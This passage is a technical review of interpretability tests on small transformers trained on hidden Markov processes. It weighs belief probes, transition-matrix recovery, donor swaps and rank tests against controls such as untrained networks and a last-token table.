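Linear probes for the exact belief reached an R² of 0.925 in the easy setting, 0.849 in the medium and 0.777 in the hard. From these results alone, a tester would probably conclude that the networks track beliefs in all three settings.

The controls undermine that conclusion. In the earlier comparison, probes on untrained networks did about as well, and probes on the last four tokens did at least as well. In the hard setting, a probe could read beliefs quite accurately even from networks that predicted worse than uniform guessing.

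The output rules help explain this. In the hard setting, one token changes the odds between two states by a factor of at most 1.85, compared with 26 in the easy setting. Effects this small combine almost additively, so the belief is close to a weighted sum of the recent tokens. A linear probe can compute that sum itself from any activations that preserve the tokens.

Even a successful probe would have shown little, because in all three settings, as in Mess3, each belief gives a different next-token distribution. The exclusive-or process that Shai and colleagues used would have been a better test.

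The probes show that the activations contain enough information to work out the belief. Comparing the trained and untrained networks gives no evidence that training put that information there, but 150 updates is too few for this to be strong evidence that training can't. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for 10 million updates each. Both the excess loss and the belief probe's error kept falling, roughly as power laws. In one run of 100 million updates, the probe's error eventually rose again and seemed to level off, possibly because the network was settling on a representation close to the exact beliefs but not identical to them. The process and the training method differ from X's, so the numbers of updates aren't directly comparable.

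### Recovering the transition matrix

The next test estimates the transition matrix $T$ from transitions between four clusters of activations. X matches the clusters to latent states so that they agree best with the true states, then averages the KL divergence from the true matrix over the four rows.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained networks | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained networks | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
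| Shuffled labels | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |

The trained networks pass the comparison with shuffled labels clearly in the easy setting, less clearly in the medium one, and not at all in the hard one. Only the medium result holds up when the trained networks are compared with untrained ones.

The untrained networks do well in the easy setting because their activations still contain the latest token, which is nearly enough to identify the state in that setting. Clusters that only group activations by token therefore follow one another much as the states do. The first version of X's paper provides similar evidence from other processes with randomly drawn outputs. In its easy family, clusters of the embeddings, before any attention, gave a divergence of 0.311, compared with 0.265 for clusters taken after the second block.

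That version also contains a false positive. In a family whose transitions were almost uniform, the divergence was only 0.027, the lowest of the six families, but the clusters matched the true state 25.7 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. Any clusters that follow one another more or less at random will reproduce a nearly uniform matrix, so a low divergence means little until the tester knows what an uninformed method would score on the same process.

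The medium effect is about 18 per cent of the untrained networks' divergence, and it remains significant after correcting for testing three settings (p = 3 × 0.009 = 0.027). Because there were only five seeds, this is modest evidence that training arranged the activations a little more like the latent states.

X tried three further checks:

- **Markov order.** This asks whether knowing the current cluster helps predict the next one. It helped clearly in the easy setting, less in the medium one and not noticeably in the hard one. The tokens themselves follow one another in a predictable way in the easy setting, so clusters of tokens should pass as well.
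- **A second transition matrix.** The same decline from easy to hard appeared, which suggests that it doesn't depend on one particular $T$. The repetition doesn't remove the problem that tokens nearly name the states in the easy setting.
- **A sparse autoencoder.** This is a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. It did not improve the recovered transitions.

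### Donor swaps and state forcing

X uses donor swaps, which replace the activations at one position with those from another sequence, the donor. If the clusters capture states that matter for prediction, a donor in a different state should change the predictions more than one in the same state.

| KL divergence after the swap | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor in the same state | 0.0087 | 0.0073 | 0.0010 |
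| Donor in a different state | 0.2356 | 0.0795 | 0.0030 |

The wrong-state donor had about 27 times the effect of the same-state donor in the easy setting, 11 times in the medium one and 3 times in the hard one.

State forcing writes in a cluster's average activation instead of one donor's. If the latent state is $i$, the process moves once and then emits a token, so the target for the predictions is

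$$p_i = e_i\, T E,$$

where $e_i$ is a row vector with a 1 for state $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and $E$ is the matrix of output probabilities. X reports the same decline from easy to hard for this test. The first version of the paper gives figures for its own families, with three seeds each. The edit was at position 20, on up to 256 sequences per run, and the table shows the remaining divergence from the target.

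| Family | No edit | Matching cluster's average | True state's average | Wrong cluster's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.438 | 0.107 | 0.136 | 0.404 |
| Persistent states | 0.358 | 0.068 | 0.103 | 0.475 |
| Ambiguous tokens | 0.054 | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.049 |
| Nearly uniform transitions | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

In the first two families, only the matching cluster brings the predictions much closer to the target. This difference is faint with ambiguous tokens. With nearly uniform transitions, the wrong cluster works as well as the matching one because all four targets are practically the same.

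Even an ideal predictor would not reach zero here. The target is calculated as if the state were known with certainty, but no sequence can reveal the state with certainty when every state can emit every token. This probably also explains why the clusters did better than averages over the true states. Many sequences in state 1 look as if they were in another state, and these pull the average away from the target.

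These results are weak evidence that the networks use the states, because X edited the output of the second and last block. A complete swap there always reproduces the network's predictions for the donor sequence, so a tester could get the same numbers without any intervention by comparing the network's predictions for the two sequences. Forcing is nearly as uninformative, because it roughly averages the predictions for the sequences in a cluster.

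The interventions do establish that sequences in the same cluster lead to similar predictions and sequences in different clusters lead to different ones. The last-token table would show the same pattern, since it gives identical predictions after any two sequences that end in the same token. A better test would intervene after the first block and check over several more tokens whether the effect changes as $T$ requires.

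### Where stopping early would have led

| Last test taken into account | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss within 0.02 nats | process learned | process learned | process learned |
| Belief probes | beliefs tracked | beliefs tracked | beliefs tracked, less exactly |
| The same probes on untrained networks and token histories | no evidence | no evidence | no evidence |
| Transitions against shuffled labels | transitions recovered | partly recovered | not recovered |
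| Transitions against untrained networks | no effect of training | small effect of training | no effect of training |
| Swaps and forcing | states in use | states in use | barely any effect |
| The same edits, allowing for their site | nothing beyond outputs | nothing beyond outputs | nothing beyond outputs |

A tester using only the belief probes would have concluded that all 15 networks had recovered the process. If the tester had then compared transitions only with shuffled labels and run the swaps, all three results would have agreed. The results would have been strongest in the easy setting, so the tester would have been most confident where the last-token table does best. Agreement between tests adds little evidence when the same alternative, here the last-token table, passes all of them.

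After all the controls, the results for the easy setting are inconclusive. Those networks may track the state, but the tests do not distinguish them from a table of token pairs. Only the medium setting gives positive evidence that training had an effect, and that evidence is about the activations, not how the network uses them.

### Why the hard setting fails

Failure to recover the transitions in the hard setting is weak evidence against a network, because even a perfect network could fail. Suppose an observer considers all four states equally likely and then reads token 1. In the easy setting, its belief about which state emitted the token becomes (0.83, 0.03, 0.03, 0.11). In the hard setting, it becomes (0.35, 0.20, 0.19, 0.26). Over a long sequence, beliefs in the easy setting tend to gather in separate regions, while those in the hard setting form a smooth cloud around the middle. Dividing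 that cloud into four clusters puts the boundaries in more or less arbitrary places, so moves between clusters reflect how beliefs drift, not how the latent state changes.

The first version of X in effect tested this directly by clustering the ideal observer's exact beliefs instead of a network's activations. In the easy family, the resulting transitions had a divergence of 0.073. In the family with ambiguous tokens, the average was 0.565, with a standard deviation of 0.715 over three seeds, so a perfect predictor would often have failed the test. The networks' own activations gave a lower divergence of 0.441.

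The newer results show a similar sign that clustering lost information the activations contained. In the hard setting, an ideal observer identifies the state correctly 38.0 per cent of the time. A linear probe on the trained networks reached 37.0 per cent, but the clusters reached only 29.1 per cent.

However, the loss is separate evidence that these networks had learned almost nothing, so the hard result should not be counted as a plain false negative. Finding out whether a network can learn the hard process would require training it until its excess loss was well below 0.009 nats. The test itself should compare beliefs or predicted probabilities instead of clusters.

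### How far the results extend

X is the only author, and all the main runs use the same family of small processes. X made the edits at a single site and position. The clustering also used the true number of states and the best-fitting match between clusters and states, which a tester studying an unknown process would not have. X added some of the controls after the first version, so the medium effect should be treated as provisional until it is confirmed on new seeds.

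The benchmark is still a useful example. The later controls changed the conclusion, and X plainly reports the negative results for the belief probes and the autoencoder.

### Tests of continuations

The compression and distinction scores would need changes to work here. In the easy setting, every token has a probability of at least 0.03 after any sequence, so with a threshold of 0.01 an ideal model accepts every continuation. Its compression score would be perfect and its distinction recall undefined.

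A tester could compare probabilities instead, using two sets of paired histories. In the first set, the two histories would have nearly equal exact beliefs but different recent tokens, and the network should give the same probabilities to all 216 three-token continuations. In the second set, the two histories would end in the same token but differ before it. Token 2 is a good final token in the easy setting because no state emits it often, so the earlier tokens matter more. The last-token table gives the same predictions after 1 1 1 2 and 3 3 3 2, but an ideal predictor generally doesn't. The tester should first calculate the difference between the ideal predictions for each pair in the second set, and drop those where it is smaller than the network's ordinary error.

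Another option doesn't need the number of states in advance. Put histories in the rows of a matrix and futures in the columns, and fill each cell with the probability of that history followed by that future. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026) uses such a matrix, called a Hankel matrix, for processes that also involve actions. Without actions, each cell is

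$$\Pr(h f) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \Pr(h, s_i)\,\Pr(f \mid s_i),$$

so the matrix is a product of one with four columns and one with four rows, and its rank is at most four. If the matrix built from a network's probabilities clearly needs a fifth dimension, the network has not matched a four-state process.

Passing would mean much less, because the uniform model and the last-token table fitted to this process would also pass. The uniform model has rank one, and the table has rank at most four because each of its predictions is a mixture of the four states' output rows. The bound applies only to probabilities. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) finds that a related matrix of logits, the scores from which a model computes probabilities, is close to low rank in language models, but the rank of that matrix would not reflect the number of latent states in the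 same way.

A tester could also let a network generate long sequences, fit a four-state hidden Markov model to them and compare the fitted transitions with $T$. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) similarly uses sampled continuations to recover a transformer's implicit beliefs about the task behind a prompt. The hidden parameters in its tasks stay fixed throughout a sequence, whereas the latent state here keeps changing. A long continuation could therefore reveal the transition rule, but it would soon lose any trace of the starting state.

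### Longer and rarer sequences

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) give a good example of a length test on hidden Markov models in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*. They trained transformers on sequences that each began with a description of a new five-state process, with 20 predictions per sequence, and compared the entropy of the network's predictions with the exact value, in bits. The second row is for a network with no attention in its top two layers.

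| Average entropy error | 20 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transformer | 0.000075 | 0.0125 | 0.0288 |
| No attention in the top two layers | 0.0016 | 0.555 | 1.79 |

Both errors are tiny at the trained length, and the difference between the two networks is clear only on longer sequences. Different predictions can have the same entropy, so a tester should also measure the KL divergence from the exact predictions, which was 0.00011 nats at the trained length.

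On X's process, varying sequence length alone would not expose a network that has only learned the last-token table, the most important rival, because that table works equally well at any length. Rare sequences would be more useful. Every string is valid in all three settings, so the tester can choose strings in which the older tokens matter most, such as a long run of token 1 followed by several 2s. The exact belief update still gives the right prediction after such a string, however unlikely it is. The tester could search for the strings on which the ideal predictor and the last-token table differ most, then check which one each trained network's predictions are closer to.
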